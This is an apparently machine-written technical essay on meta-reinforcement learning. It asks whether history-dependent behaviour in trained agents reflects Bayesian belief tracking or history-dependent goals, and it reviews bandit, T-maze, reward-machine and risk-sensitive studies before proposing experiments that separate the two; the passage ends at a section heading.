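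Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained an LSTM for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls each on two-armed bandits with the uniform priors used above, then froze its weights. On new bandits, the network lost less reward than two standard hand-designed algorithms, but more than the Gittins index, a rule that is Bayes-optimal for an endless series of pulls with discounted rewards. These results are for the best five of 100 training configurations. When the researchers removed rewards from the network's inputs, it did no better than chance, as one would expect if it used rewards as evidence about the arms.

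Alver and Precup interpret the recurrent layer of such a network as a state estimator, the part of a POMDP agent that updates its belief, and the layer above it as the part that chooses an action from that belief. To test this, they trained a comparison agent, RL¹. They reset its memory state after every episode but told it which task it was in from the second episode on. In a bandit where one arm always gave a reward and the other never did, both agents guessed once and then chose the right arm, averaging 9.5 rewards in ten pulls. In a corridor with a goal at one end, both agents searched for the goal in the first episode and walked straight to it in the second.

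Alver and Precup conclude that RL² carries a belief about the task from one episode to the next. Their results show that its memory was as useful as being told the task. But in both environments one episode is enough to identify the task, so the agents never had to weigh uncertain evidence across episodes. An agent that preferred to repeat rewarded actions and switch after unrewarded ones would also average 9.5 in the bandit.

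They also use their interpretation to explain why RL² does badly when rewards are sparse, arguing that the state estimator can't update its belief without a reward. This seems too strong, since a Bayesian who reaches the left end of the corridor and finds nothing learns that the goal is on the right. Sparse rewards may instead make it hard for the training algorithm to find a good policy.

### Whether training reaches the optimum

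The derivation describes the best possible policy, which a real training run may not reach. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) states that for a trained network to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy, the network must be expressive enough and the optimiser must be able to find the global optimum.

Duan and colleagues separated these two conditions. With 5 arms and 100 pulls, RL² won 78.7 times on average, against 78.3 for an approximation to the Gittins index. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it fell behind, at 438.9 against 463.7. They then trained the same network to imitate the Gittins approximation, and it scored just as well. So the network was capable of the better policy, but training on reward hadn't produced it.

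Training for reward has particular trouble teaching an agent to seek information when that means giving up immediate reward. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) uses a bandit with ten ordinary arms, one of which gives a reward of 5 while the others give 1. An eleventh arm, the "oracle", gives a tenth of the winning arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the winning arm. Pulling the oracle first is the best strategy, even with only two pulls. But a network that hasn't yet learned to interpret the oracle's rewards gets an average of just 0.55 from pulling it, compared with 1.4 from a random ordinary arm, so early training pushes the network away from the oracle. Kuo and colleagues found that conventional meta-RL struggled on tasks that required active information seeking, while a version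 that also learned to predict its observations and rewards succeeded.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) show in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of meta-training, so further training should leave a network that reaches the optimum unchanged.

### Tasks outside the training distribution

The prior in the derivation is the distribution of training tasks, and the correct belief depends on it. After one loss on arm 1, the expected reward from arm 2 is still 0.5 if the two arms are independent. If the winning probabilities of the two arms add up to 1 in every training bandit, the same loss raises it to 0.667. A network trained on one kind of bandit will update incorrectly on the other.

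A task that never occurred in training causes a deeper problem. Suppose an agent has trained on the ten-run maze without a cue, and someone then moves the goal to the entrance. The agent tries the left side, then the right, and finds nothing. Both training tasks now have probability zero, so Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero. Z(h) is also zero, so this history has no weight in J. What the agent does next depends on how the network happens to generalise. Ortega and colleagues give the same warning about episodes longer than those in training.

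Alver and Precup cite a simulated ant robot that RL² had trained to walk forwards and that couldn't then learn to walk backwards. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) studied such failures more systematically, comparing algorithms that are guaranteed, under certain assumptions, to adapt to any task with algorithms that lack this guarantee. Those with the guarantee usually adapted to tasks outside the training distribution, though poor exploration sometimes stopped them. Those without it adapted only after the researchers continued to train all of their components on the new tasks, which isn't possible for an agent that can adapt only through its memory.

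Ortega and colleagues argue that an agent with limited memory can meta-learn from a single long stream of data, without a designer supplying a distribution of tasks. An agent with finitely many memory states must keep returning to at least one of them. If we cut the stream at each return to that state, every piece begins with the agent in the same memory state, but the process that generates the data may be in a different state each time. To the agent, these pieces are like separate tasks whose identity is hidden. They warn that what such an agent learns is hard to control.

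### The choice of objective

Training on Bayes-filtered data produces Bayes-optimal actions only if the training maximises an expected sum of rewards. Ortega and colleagues also describe training a network to predict what an expert who knows the task would do. The network learns to take each action with the probability that the expert would take it, a strategy called Thompson sampling. In the bandit with two pulls left, each arm is equally likely to be the better one, so this network would pull arm 2 only half the time. It updates its beliefs correctly but doesn't factor the value of information into its choice of arm.

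Changing which rewards count also changes the best policy. Beck and colleagues discuss training in which rewards from the first few episodes don't count. Suppose the agent has won twice and lost once on arm 1, has never tried arm 2, and again has two pulls left. If both pulls count, the expected total reward is 1.2 from starting with arm 1 and 1.133 from starting with arm 2, so the agent should stay with arm 1. If only the last pull counts, the expected reward is 0.6 from starting with arm 1 and 0.633 from starting with arm 2, so it should explore. Someone who saw only the agent's choices might think it was more curious in the second case, though its beliefs are the same in both.

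Ortega and colleagues allow the reward for a step to depend on the whole past. The backward calculation still works, but the agent may then need to remember more than its belief. For example, if a win counted double after a losing pull, the agent would have to remember the last result even when that result provided no evidence.

### Too little memory

In the derivation, the agent can choose a separate action for each history. An agent that can't tell some of its histories apart has to use one rule for all of them, and the best rule may conflict with what seems best given its beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, illustrate this with an absent-minded driver on a highway. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (worth 0), the second leads to the driver's home (worth 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (worth 1).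 The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one.

One bit of memory would get the driver home every time. Without it, the driver must exit with the same probability q at both places, which earns an average of

4q(1−q) + (1−q)²

The first term is the chance of passing the first exit and taking the second, multiplied by 4, and the second term is the chance of reaching the motel. The driver does best by exiting with probability q = 1/3, which earns 4/3 on average. Always exiting earns 0 and never exiting earns 1, so choosing at random is better than either. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that random choice can beat every fixed rule only in problems where the agent can pass twice through what looks to it like the same situation.

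Now suppose the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders. Under this plan they always reach the first exit and reach the second two-thirds of the time, so this is the first exit with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If they keep to the plan, they can expect 0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.6. If they exit with probability 2/3 from now on, they can expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. A driver who switches because 1.8 is higher will also switch at the first exit, and exiting with probability 2/3 throughout earns an average of only 1. The only rule the driver would never want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9, which earns about 1.19, less than the original plan.

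The conflict arises because the driver's rule at the first exit also determines how often they reach the second. In the derivation, what the agent did after a history couldn't affect its chance of reaching that history. Piccione and Rubinstein note that for an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done, a plan is optimal exactly when the agent would never want to revise it.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that planning and acting involve different considerations but that there is no paradox. The driver can remove the conflict by taking their behaviour at the other exit as given, an approach Piccione and Rubinstein also examine. If the driver will exit there with probability 1/3, exiting and driving on now have the same expected payoff, 1.6, so the driver has no reason to change the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning appealing but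 neither universally valid.

In practice, reward training settles which exit probability is best in the absent-minded driver problem, because it compares whole policies by their average return. A network with the same memory state at both exits would therefore do best to exit a third of the time. Someone trying to infer the network's preferences from this behavior could get them wrong. If they assumed that it assigned a probability of 0.6 to being at the first exit, and that it had chosen the best exit probability from there on, they would conclude that it valued the motel at 2 instead of 1.

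### What optimal reward leaves undecided

Even if training works perfectly, reward determines the agent's behaviour only where its choices affect its return. In the T-maze with two 80% cues, both turns are worth the same when the cues disagree. An agent that always follows the first cue is therefore Bayes-optimal, with an average return of 3.18, and so is one that tosses a coin when the cues disagree. With three cues, following the first still earns 3.18, while following the majority earns 3.57. Training would therefore favour following the majority, but it wouldn't remove a preference for the first cue that only applies when the cues are tied.

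Reward also doesn't determine what an optimal agent would do after histories it never encounters. Suppose a bandit task allows three pulls. An agent that loses its first pull on arm 1 should switch to arm 2, so its first two pulls are never a loss and then a win on arm 1. What it would do after that sequence therefore has no effect on its return. Random exploration during training produces some of these histories, but they become rarer as the policy improves. An experimenter who forces an agent into one of them may be observing behaviour that training did little to shape.

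Finally, the derivation describes the network's actions but not how the network produces them. Ortega and colleagues stress that the training objective doesn't require memory to be minimal, and that networks with different random starting weights can end up with different memory states. A network might store "win, then loss" and "loss, then win" separately and still choose the same arm after both. According to Kuo and colleagues, meta-RL agents often act almost optimally without learning compact belief states. Finding the order of past events in an agent's memory is therefore weak evidence that the agent's goals depend on that order.

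## Memory that serves a history-dependent objective

Suppose a robot has to patrol four rooms in the order A, B, C, D. It knows the map and sees its exact position at every step, so nothing about the environment is hidden. It still needs memory, because when it stands between B and C, it can't tell from its position which room comes next. Two bits are enough to record the next room. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses this patrol on a four-by-four grid as an example.

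The T-maze agent needed memory to keep evidence about which side the goal was on. The robot's memory records only its progress through the task, as it has no evidence to keep. It needs this record because of the reward its designer chose, but that reward doesn't settle what the trained robot's goal is. The robot may aim to complete its rounds in order. Or it may just expect the next reward in B, and would go straight to C if it learned that the reward was there instead.

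### Tasks that no reward on states can express

A designer cannot always avoid the need for memory by choosing a cleverer reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks a designer can convey to a learner with Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, the paper proves that there are tasks that no Markov reward conveys.

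One of their examples is "always move in the same direction", on a grid where the state is the agent's position. The agent may go in any of the four directions, as long as it keeps to it. If a Markov reward made all four constant-direction policies optimal from every cell, every move would be optimal in every cell, so an agent that zigzagged would earn as much as one that went straight. A reward for repeating the previous move would favour going straight, but the agent would then have to remember its previous move.

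Some of the tasks that Abel and colleagues show to be inexpressible are less interesting. The researchers judge a policy by its return from the start state, so no reward can rank one policy above another if the two differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. But inexpressible tasks aren't rare. When the researchers drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, they found inexpressible sets in nearly every setting they tried, and they found more when the acceptable policies had less in common.

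The theorem assumes a fixed description of the state, since adding the previous move to the state would make the reward Markov again. It also concerns which policies a reward makes optimal. Abel and colleagues leave the learning process for later work, so the theorem doesn't establish what goals an agent would develop when trained on a given reward.

### Reward machines and transition machines

A reward machine is a compact way to write down a reward that depends on the past. It is a finite automaton, which means that it has a finite number of internal states, or nodes, and moves between them according to fixed rules. It starts at one node, and each event in the environment may move it to another:

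u' = δ(u, event)

The reward for a step then depends on the current node u as well as on what the agent sees and does. The patrol needs four nodes, one for each room that can come next. If the robot passes through cells labelled A, A, A, B, C, the machine changes node at the first A, at B and at C, and ends at the node where D comes next. An agent that knows both its position and the current node faces an ordinary MDP.

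In the patrol, the past affects only the reward. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes a task in which the past also affects what the agent can do. The agent moves between a corridor and three rooms. One room contains a key, a locked room contains a toilet, and the third room contains a sofa. Sitting on the sofa earns a reward of 1 if the agent has already visited the toilet; otherwise, it ends the episode without a reward. The agent sees only which area it is in, not whether it has the key.

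| Events so far | Moving up from the corridor leads to | Reward for sitting on the sofa |
|---|---|---|
| None | The corridor (the door is locked) | 0 |
| Key | The locked room | 0 |
| Key, then toilet | The locked room | 1 |

There are only three rows because the agent can't reach the toilet without the key. The smallest reward machine that predicts the rewards has two nodes, "toilet not visited" and "toilet visited". Its nodes don't record whether the agent has the key, because having the key never changes the reward for an action.

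An agent that relied on this machine alone would have to do the same thing in the corridor, before it had visited the toilet, whether or not it had the key. If it always went to fetch the key, it would keep returning to the room where it had found the key, and if it always tried the door, it would never get the key. Choosing at random would eventually work but waste many steps.

Wu and colleagues therefore add a transition machine, which is built in the same way but predicts the next observation instead of the reward. Here the transition machine has two nodes, "no key" and "key". An agent that knows its area and the current node of each machine can act optimally. A single reward machine with three nodes could replace both machines, but it would distinguish between histories that earn the same rewards. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) gives a general reason for tracking more than the reward.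 It builds on the idea that a memory good for predicting the next observation is also good for acting when part of the state is hidden.

The node of the transition machine is a very simple belief state. This environment is deterministic and always starts the same way, so an agent that knows its rules can always be certain whether the door will open. The visit to the toilet, by contrast, affects only the reward.

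What each machine has to track depends on what the agent can observe, even when the designer wants the same behaviour. If the agent could see the key in its hand, the transition machine would need only one node. If a lamp above the sofa came on once the agent had visited the toilet, the reward machine would need only one node.

### Inferring the machines from data

Wu and colleagues infer both machines from traces, records of events, observations, actions and rewards. Their algorithm first builds a tree with a separate node for every sequence of events in the traces. The tree reproduces the data exactly but can't predict what happens after a new sequence, so the algorithm then tries to merge the tree's nodes.

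For the transition machine, the algorithm may merge two nodes if the same action in the same area never led to different observations, and if any further merges this forces also fit the data. In the sofa task, it can merge "key" with "key, then toilet", because the door opens in both cases. For the reward machine, it compares rewards instead of observations, so it can merge "none" with "key". If the traces cover every part of the true machine and contain evidence against every wrong merge, the algorithm is guaranteed to find the smallest correct machine.

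The order in which the algorithm infers the machines matters. Suppose the agent now gets its reward for entering the locked room. Moving up from the corridor then earns 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm that used only areas, actions and rewards would give the reward machine two nodes, as if the reward depended on the past. But the reward depends only on entering the room, and the past matters only because it determines whether the door opens.

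To avoid this mistake, Wu and colleagues infer the transition machine first and add its current node to each observation. "In the corridor with the key" and "in the corridor without the key" then count as different observations, and the reward machine needs only one node. In a randomly generated 25-by-25 grid, the reward machine had 2 nodes with this step. Without it, the machine had 15 nodes with 10,000 traces and 218 with 1,000.

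The method separates the two kinds of dependence on the past, but someone has to specify which events count, and the environment has to be deterministic, which rules out a T-maze with an 80% cue. The traces must also include the rewards. The reward machine therefore describes what the environment rewards, not the goals of any trained agent. The algorithm could infer the same machine from the traces of an agent that acted at random.

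Shehab and colleagues infer a reward machine from an agent's behaviour, without seeing any rewards. If the agent acts differently in the same position after two sequences of events, they conclude that the sequences lead to different nodes of the machine. They search for the smallest machine that satisfies all such constraints. They prove that, given an upper limit on the number of nodes, a finite part of the policy is enough to recover the machine, except for differences that never affect the agent's behaviour.

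But this method assumes that the agent sees the full state and acts optimally, so it attributes any influence of the past on the agent's behaviour to the reward. If we applied it to a belief tracker in the T-maze and described the state as the agent's position, it would return a machine that rewards the agent for matching the cue.

Even when rewards are visible, the traces may not contain the evidence an observer needs. If every trace came from an agent that fetched the key before trying the door, the door would open every time, and the inferred transition machine would have only one node. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, analyse this problem using a T-maze with two actions, "wait" and "run". In one model of the maze, running reveals the cue that the agent saw at the start, and in the other it reveals left or right at random. Both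 models predict the same random observations while the agent waits, so an observer watching an agent that always waits will never learn which model is correct. They would need to see the agent run. Murjani and Patel give an algorithm that checks whether a given policy can separate two models and, if it can, returns an action that would do so.

### Remembering past earnings

An objective can also depend on the past because it is sensitive to risk. An agent that maximises its expected total reward can ignore what it has already earned, because this adds the same amount to the value of every option, but an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes cannot. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out exactly when a Markov reward is enough for three classes of task, including risk-sensitive ones.

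Suppose an agent first receives a reward of either 0 or 4, decided by a fair coin toss. It then chooses between a safe reward of 2 and a gamble that gives 5 or 0 with equal probability. The agent knows these probabilities, so it learns nothing about the gamble from the first reward, and the two possible histories are evidence-matched. The gamble gives 2.5 on average, so an agent that maximises its expected total always gambles. The table compares this objective with a tail measure, the average of the worst three-quarters of outcomes.

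| Rule | Possible totals | Average | Average of worst three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gamble | 0, 4, 5 or 9, equally likely | 4.5 | 3 |
| Always play safe | 2 or 6, equally likely | 4 | 3.33 |
| Gamble after 0, play safe after 4 | 0 (25%), 5 (25%) or 6 (50%) | 4.25 | 3.67 |
| Play safe after 0, gamble after 4 | 2 (50%), 4 (25%) or 9 (25%) | 4.25 | 2.67 |

Under the tail measure, the agent should gamble if it received 0 and play safe if it received 4. Total reward above 6 doesn't count under this measure. An agent that has 4 reaches 6 by playing safe, but the gamble could leave it 2 short. An agent that has nothing can't reach 6 either way, so it prefers the option with the higher average. Both agents have exactly the same beliefs, though an observer might think the one that gambles had learned less about the dangers of gambling.

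Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, show that a single number can carry everything an agent needs to remember for such an objective. They work with costs, but the same idea applies to rewards. If R is the total reward and α is the fraction of outcomes that counts, the tail measure is

max_s { s − E[max(s − R, 0)] / α }

The expectation is the average amount by which the total falls short of a threshold s. For the best rule above, s is 6 and the average shortfall is 1.75, which gives 6 − 1.75/0.75 = 3.67. Once s is fixed, the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall, which it can do if it remembers how far it still is from the threshold. After each reward r, a remaining distance of s becomes (s − r)/β, where β is the discount factor. Bäuerle and Ott call this number a kind of "sufficient statistic", and adding it to the state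 turns the problem into an ordinary MDP.

The agent has to keep the threshold from its original plan. If the agent that received 0 applied the tail measure only to its remaining choice, the gamble would score 1.67 and the safe option 2. It would then choose the safe option, and an agent that always reasoned this way would score only 3.33 on the original measure.

Sometimes the environment's current state already records the history the agent needs. In an example from Bäuerle and Ott, a gambler starts with 5 units of money and plays five rounds, with an 80% chance of winning each bet. A gambler who cares about nearly all outcomes bets everything every time and ends up with either 0 or 160. One who cares only about the worst 2.5% of outcomes never bets. The gambler's current money reflects the results of earlier rounds, so anyone who knows that amount, the round and the original threshold can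 work out the remaining distance to the threshold.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to many other objectives in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. They add a running record of past rewards, which they call "stock", to the state, because many objectives that concern the whole distribution of returns have no optimal policy that depends on the original state alone. An agent that tracks stock can optimise tail measures or try to keep its total reward close to a target.

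Ávila Pires and colleagues also trained a neural network to play the video game Pong and used the initial stock to specify the score they wanted. One trained network could reach various scores within a range. Its weights stayed the same, so identifying its target score requires knowing the initial stock as well.

### Training agents to be sensitive to risk

Standard meta-RL maximises expected return, so it favours risk-neutral agents. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) made agents sensitive to risk by changing the odds of random outcomes during training. For each random outcome, their method draws ten candidates from the true probabilities, then picks one with probability proportional to exp(βV), where V is the agent's current estimate of that outcome's value. The parameter β, which is unrelated to the discount factor, controls sensitivity to risk. A negative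 β makes bad outcomes more common, and a positive β makes good ones more common.

One example is a gamble that pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. With β = −1 and many candidates, the rigged environment pays 1 only about 12% of the time, so the gamble is worth about −0.76 on average. An agent trained under these conditions will prefer a guaranteed 0. For small β, an option's value is approximately its mean plus β times its variance.

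The researchers tested this with agents that chose between two urns of ten marbles, where green marbles paid 1, red ones −1 and white ones 0. In the tests, one urn contained only white marbles and the other a mixture. With β = −1, agents that could see the contents chose the white urn most of the time. As β increased, they chose the mixed urn more often, especially when its payments varied a lot. Agents with β = 0 were nearly but not exactly neutral.

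In a second experiment, the agents couldn't see the urns' contents and had to learn about them over 20 draws. The effect of β was similar. Agents with a β of zero or below always tried the certain urn first, which makes sense because a single draw from it reveals what all its marbles are worth.

These agents need memory to learn what is in the urns, but their sensitivity to risk doesn't require them to remember past earnings. The method weights outcomes only by their future value, so in the coin-toss example such an agent would make the same choice after either payment.

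It is also unclear whether to call these agents risk-averse. They maximised expected return throughout training, in an environment where their luck was bad. An agent that dislikes variance and an agent that expects bad luck would both choose the white urn.

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) uses a different tail measure, the average of the agent's expected return over the tasks where that return is lowest. Taking the expected return in each task averages out bad luck within the task before the worst tasks are selected. If the coin toss and the gamble formed a single task, an agent trained on this measure would always gamble, whatever it had received first.

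Each training step of their basic method is ordinary meta-RL on the hardest tasks in the batch. It therefore favours agents that track beliefs about the task, but with more weight on difficult tasks, and gives them no incentive to remember how much reward they have accumulated. A second version uses data more efficiently by sampling hard tasks more often. It improved returns on the worst tasks in several navigation and control environments, and sometimes average returns as well.

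### Unfamiliar situations

In an ambiguous situation, the agent doesn't know the probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people treat such situations differently from ordinary risk. Suppose someone can bet on drawing green from either an urn with equal numbers of red and green marbles or an urn whose mixture they don't know. Many people choose the known urn. If they did so because they thought the other urn held more red, they should switch to it when red becomes the winning colour, but they still choose the known urn. No single set of beliefs about the unknown urn explains a strict preference for the known one in both cases.

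Grau-Moya and colleagues produced a similar sensitivity in two stages. They first trained 20 agents separately on urns with white, red and green marbles. These agents gave similar estimates for familiar urns but disagreed about urns with new colours. The researchers then trained another agent whose only inputs were the mean and spread of the 20 agents' estimates for each option, its own memory, and its last action and reward. Its training also included blue marbles, which were new to the first 20 agents.

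The researchers tested the agents with yellow marbles, which none of them had seen before. The top-level agent tended to avoid urns with yellow marbles if blue marbles had carried a penalty in training, and to choose those urns if blue marbles had carried a reward. The same thing happened in a grid world where agents collected marbles from the floor and encountered grey ones for the first time. Agents with bad experiences of blue marbles picked up fewer grey ones and missed slightly more of the green marbles they were supposed to collect.

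Here too, the training objective was expected return. The top-level agent had learned that disagreement among the 20 estimates usually meant a penalty or a reward, so it may have expected the same from the new marbles rather than having any attitude to ambiguity itself. In the grid world, it also treated unusual average estimates as a sign of ambiguity. The agent's weights stored the effects of its training, so two agents trained differently could start an episode with the same empty memory, see the same urns and still choose differently.

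## Experiments that separate inference from preference

A trained network is a program, so an experimenter can run several copies from the same starting point, give each copy a different past, change what it sees and edit its memory. Four tests use this control to create situations in which a belief tracker and an agent with a history-dependent goal should act differently.

### Histories with the same evidence

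The simplest test is to give two copies of an agent different histories that lead to the same belief state. A belief tracker should act the same way after both. An agent whose goal depends on something that differs between the histories, such as which event came last, may act differently.

Suppose a slot-machine arm is equally likely to be good, paying 1 with probability 0.8, or bad, paying 1 with probability 0.2. A win multiplies the odds that the arm is good by 4 and a loss divides them by 4, so "win, loss" and "loss, win" both bring the belief that it is good back to 0.5. The next pull then pays 0.5 on average.

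To measure how much the agent values the arm after each history, the experimenter can offer it a final choice between pulling the arm and taking a fixed payment. The choice has to be the last one, because otherwise the agent might pull the arm just to learn more about it. A belief tracker takes any payment above 0.5, whichever history it has seen. An agent that gets an extra 0.05 from pulling an arm that has just won will instead require at least 0.55 after "loss, win". Only offers between 0.5 and 0.55 distinguish the two agents, so the experimenter has to try a range of payments. At exactly 0.5 the belief tracker is indifferent, so its choice is uninformative.

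The calculation changes if the arm can switch between good and bad. Suppose it does so with probability 0.1 between pulls. After a win the belief is 0.8, but by the next pull it has fallen to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A loss then gives

0.74 × 0.2 / (0.74 × 0.2 + 0.26 × 0.8) ≈ 0.42

The same steps give 0.58 for "loss, win". The more recent result counts more because the arm has had less time to change since then.

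| History on the switching arm | Belief that the arm was good at the last pull | Average payment from the next pull |
|---|---|---|
| win, loss | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| loss, win | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| loss, loss, win | 0.44 | 0.47 |

If the fixed payment is 0.5, a belief tracker takes it after "win, loss" and pulls the arm after "loss, win". An experimenter who thought the arm never changed would conclude that the agent preferred arms that had won recently, but the order effect comes from inference. The agent makes that inference using the rules it learned in training, so a network trained on switching arms will probably keep giving extra weight to recent results when tested on an arm that never changes.

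The test still works on a switching arm, but it needs different histories. "Win, loss" and "loss, loss, win" lead to nearly the same belief, although one ends in a loss and the other in a win. A belief tracker takes a payment of 0.5 after either history. The agent with the 0.05 bonus values the arm at about 0.52 after "loss, loss, win", so it pulls the arm instead.

Poor memory can also produce an order effect, because a network that has partly forgotten the first result will give more weight to the second, even if it doesn't prefer recent winners or expect the arm to change. An agent that passes the test isn't necessarily tracking beliefs, since one that just prefers arms with more wins than losses would treat "win, loss" and "loss, win" alike. The agent also earns the same total from both histories, so comparing them can't show whether it takes fewer risks once it has enough reward. Testing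 for this requires histories that differ in earnings but not in evidence, like the coin toss that paid 0 or 4.

### What people's past choices reveal

Economists have worked on a similar problem for decades, though they can't run copies of a person. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, starts from the common finding that people who have experienced something, such as unemployment, are more likely to experience it again. The experience may have changed them or their circumstances. Or they may already have differed from other people in ways the economist can't see, and the first spell of unemployment only revealed that difference.

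Heckman illustrates this with urns of red and black balls. Suppose half the people have urns that are 80% red, the other half have urns that are 20% red, and everyone puts each ball back after drawing it. The second draw is red for 68% of people who drew red first and 32% of those who drew black first. The first draw predicts the second because it shows which kind of urn a person probably has, even though the urns never change. In another of Heckman's schemes, everyone starts with the same urn and adds red balls after drawing red, so past draws predict later ones because they change the urn's contents.

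Telling these cases apart takes repeated records of the same individuals, because each person's chance of drawing red stays constant in the first scheme but grows with every red ball in the second. The difference can matter for policy. A short-term programme that gets people into work has lasting benefits if unemployment itself makes them less employable, but not if people merely differ in employability. Heckman found that past work affected current work among married women beyond childbearing age, but that methods that handled unseen differences between women badly greatly overstated the effect.

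Experiments on networks can have the same problem when they pool records from different networks. Suppose one network always turns left in the T-maze and another always turns right. In the pooled data, each turn perfectly predicts the next one, though neither network remembers anything. Testing copies of a single network avoids this problem.

Even when past choices really do affect later ones, they can do so in more than one way. Frick and colleagues, in slides that credit the typology to Heckman, list habit, where consuming something changes a person's preferences, and experimentation, where it changes their beliefs. Someone who orders the same dish again may have grown attached to it or may have learned that it is good.

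In *Dynamic Random Utility*, Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) mainly study the case where past choices only reveal what a person is like, and ask how this limits the ways behaviour can depend on history. Under one of their axioms, "contraction history independence", if adding options to a menu doesn't change the share of people who choose a particular option, then the people who choose it must make the same later choices with or without the additions.

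Their example has two stores, A and B, with similar customers. Both sell one non-organic milk and one organic milk. In the first week, store B also sells a second organic brand, which it drops in the second week.

| First-week purchase | Share at store A | Buy non-organic next week | Share at store B | Buy non-organic next week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-organic | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| First organic brand | 20% | 60% | 15% | 65% |
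| Second organic brand | – | – | 5% | 45% |

The non-organic milk has an 80% share at both stores, so the axiom requires its buyers to behave alike in the second week, and they do. Every kind of customer who prefers it to the two rivals at store B also prefers it to the one at store A, and would buy it there too. Since the shares are equal, no other kind of customer buys it at store A, so the economist learns nothing more about a buyer from knowing which store they went to.

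The axiom is a version of the evidence-matching test that uses the economist's evidence about the person, whereas the slot-machine test used the agent's evidence about the arm. A violation would mean that merely seeing the second organic brand had changed what people bought later, but it wouldn't show why. Customers may have come to like organic milk more through exposure to it, or they may have inferred from the fuller shelf that it was worth trying. Frick and colleagues' basic model excludes both explanations because it assumes that people's tastes and information develop independently of what they see or buy.

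The table also bears on the opposite extreme, in which tastes in the second week depend only on what a person bought in the first. Turansick (2025), in *Consumption Dependent Random Utility*, shows that among people who made the same first purchase, later choices must then be independent of the menu they first chose from. Buyers of the first organic brand break this rule, since 60% of them switch to non-organic milk at store A and 65% at store B, so drinking that brand can't fully explain their later choices. But data that obeyed the rule still wouldn't separate habit from learning, because Turansick's model covers both.

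Frick and colleagues give a condition that separates learning from changing tastes in one special case. Suppose people have fixed tastes but are unsure of them, and receive new information each week regardless of what they buy. Someone who chose organic milk over non-organic must have expected to like it more. That expectation is an average over what they might come to expect next week, so they can't already be certain to reverse it. Some of these buyers must therefore choose organic again when they face the same two brands, and if all of them switched, their tastes must have changed.

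Frick and colleagues prove that this condition is also sufficient when people make simple repeated choices and otherwise fit the paper's Bayesian model. Any such data that satisfy the condition can be described as learning about fixed tastes, even if the tastes actually changed. At store A, 40% of the organic buyers buy organic again, which is consistent with learning but doesn't establish it.

### Showing the agent the hidden state

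The disclosure test removes the agent's need to infer anything. In the T-maze, the experimenter shows a left cue, puts the goal on the right and lets the agent see the goal when it reaches the junction. A belief tracker turns right because it no longer needs the cue to locate the goal, while an agent that wants to match the cue turns left.

The same test could show whether the patrolling robot prefers to visit its rooms in a particular order. If the robot still goes to room B first when a light it understands shows that the next reward is in room C, it probably does.

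An agent with mixed motives can pass the basic version of the test. If it values reaching the goal at 4 and matching the cue at 0.5, it will follow the goal to the uncued side. To detect the weaker motive, the experimenter can place a visible reward on each side, worth 4 on the uncued side and 3.7 on the cued side. A belief tracker will choose the uncued side, but the mixed agent will choose the cued side because it values that side at 3.7 + 0.5 = 4.2.

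The test depends on the agent understanding and trusting what it sees. Suppose the experimenter shows the agent a sign instead of the goal itself. If the agent learned in training that the cue is correct 95% of the time, and it treats the sign as 80% reliable, then its belief that the goal is on the left is 19/23, or about 0.83, after a left cue and a sign pointing right, so it will turn left to reach the goal. An agent that has never seen such a sign may ignore it.

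Training the agent to read the sign solves this problem but can create another. If the training includes episodes where the sign contradicts the cue, rewards will teach the agent to follow the sign and may remove the preference the experimenter wanted to find. It is safer to teach the sign in mazes without the cue and save the conflicts for the test. The sign should also look unlike the cue. Otherwise, an agent that wants to match the latest cue will follow the sign and be mistaken for a belief tracker.

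It is also hard to know whether the experimenter has shown the agent everything relevant. In the task with the key and the sofa, an agent that could see whether it held the key would still need to remember whether it had visited the toilet, because the sofa's reward depends on that visit. Its reliance on the past would not mean that it valued the past for its own sake.

*Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) presents a statistical test of whether earlier states and actions help predict what happens next once the current state and action are known. If they do, the recorded state is incomplete. The paper suggests adding earlier steps to the state one at a time, starting with the most recent, until the test no longer detects this dependence. If the test still detects it after many steps have been added, the environment may have a hidden state.

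In the T-maze, a record of the agent's position alone should fail the test, because the earlier cue also helps predict the reward at the junction. Adding the goal's side to the record should fix this. But the method of Shi and colleagues requires that the actions in the data depend only on the current recorded state, and an agent with memory violates that condition. The experimenter should therefore collect data with a memoryless policy, such as random movement, before testing the agent itself. Passing the test is only moderate reassurance, since a small sample may not reveal a small dependence on the past.

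### Changing the price and accuracy of information

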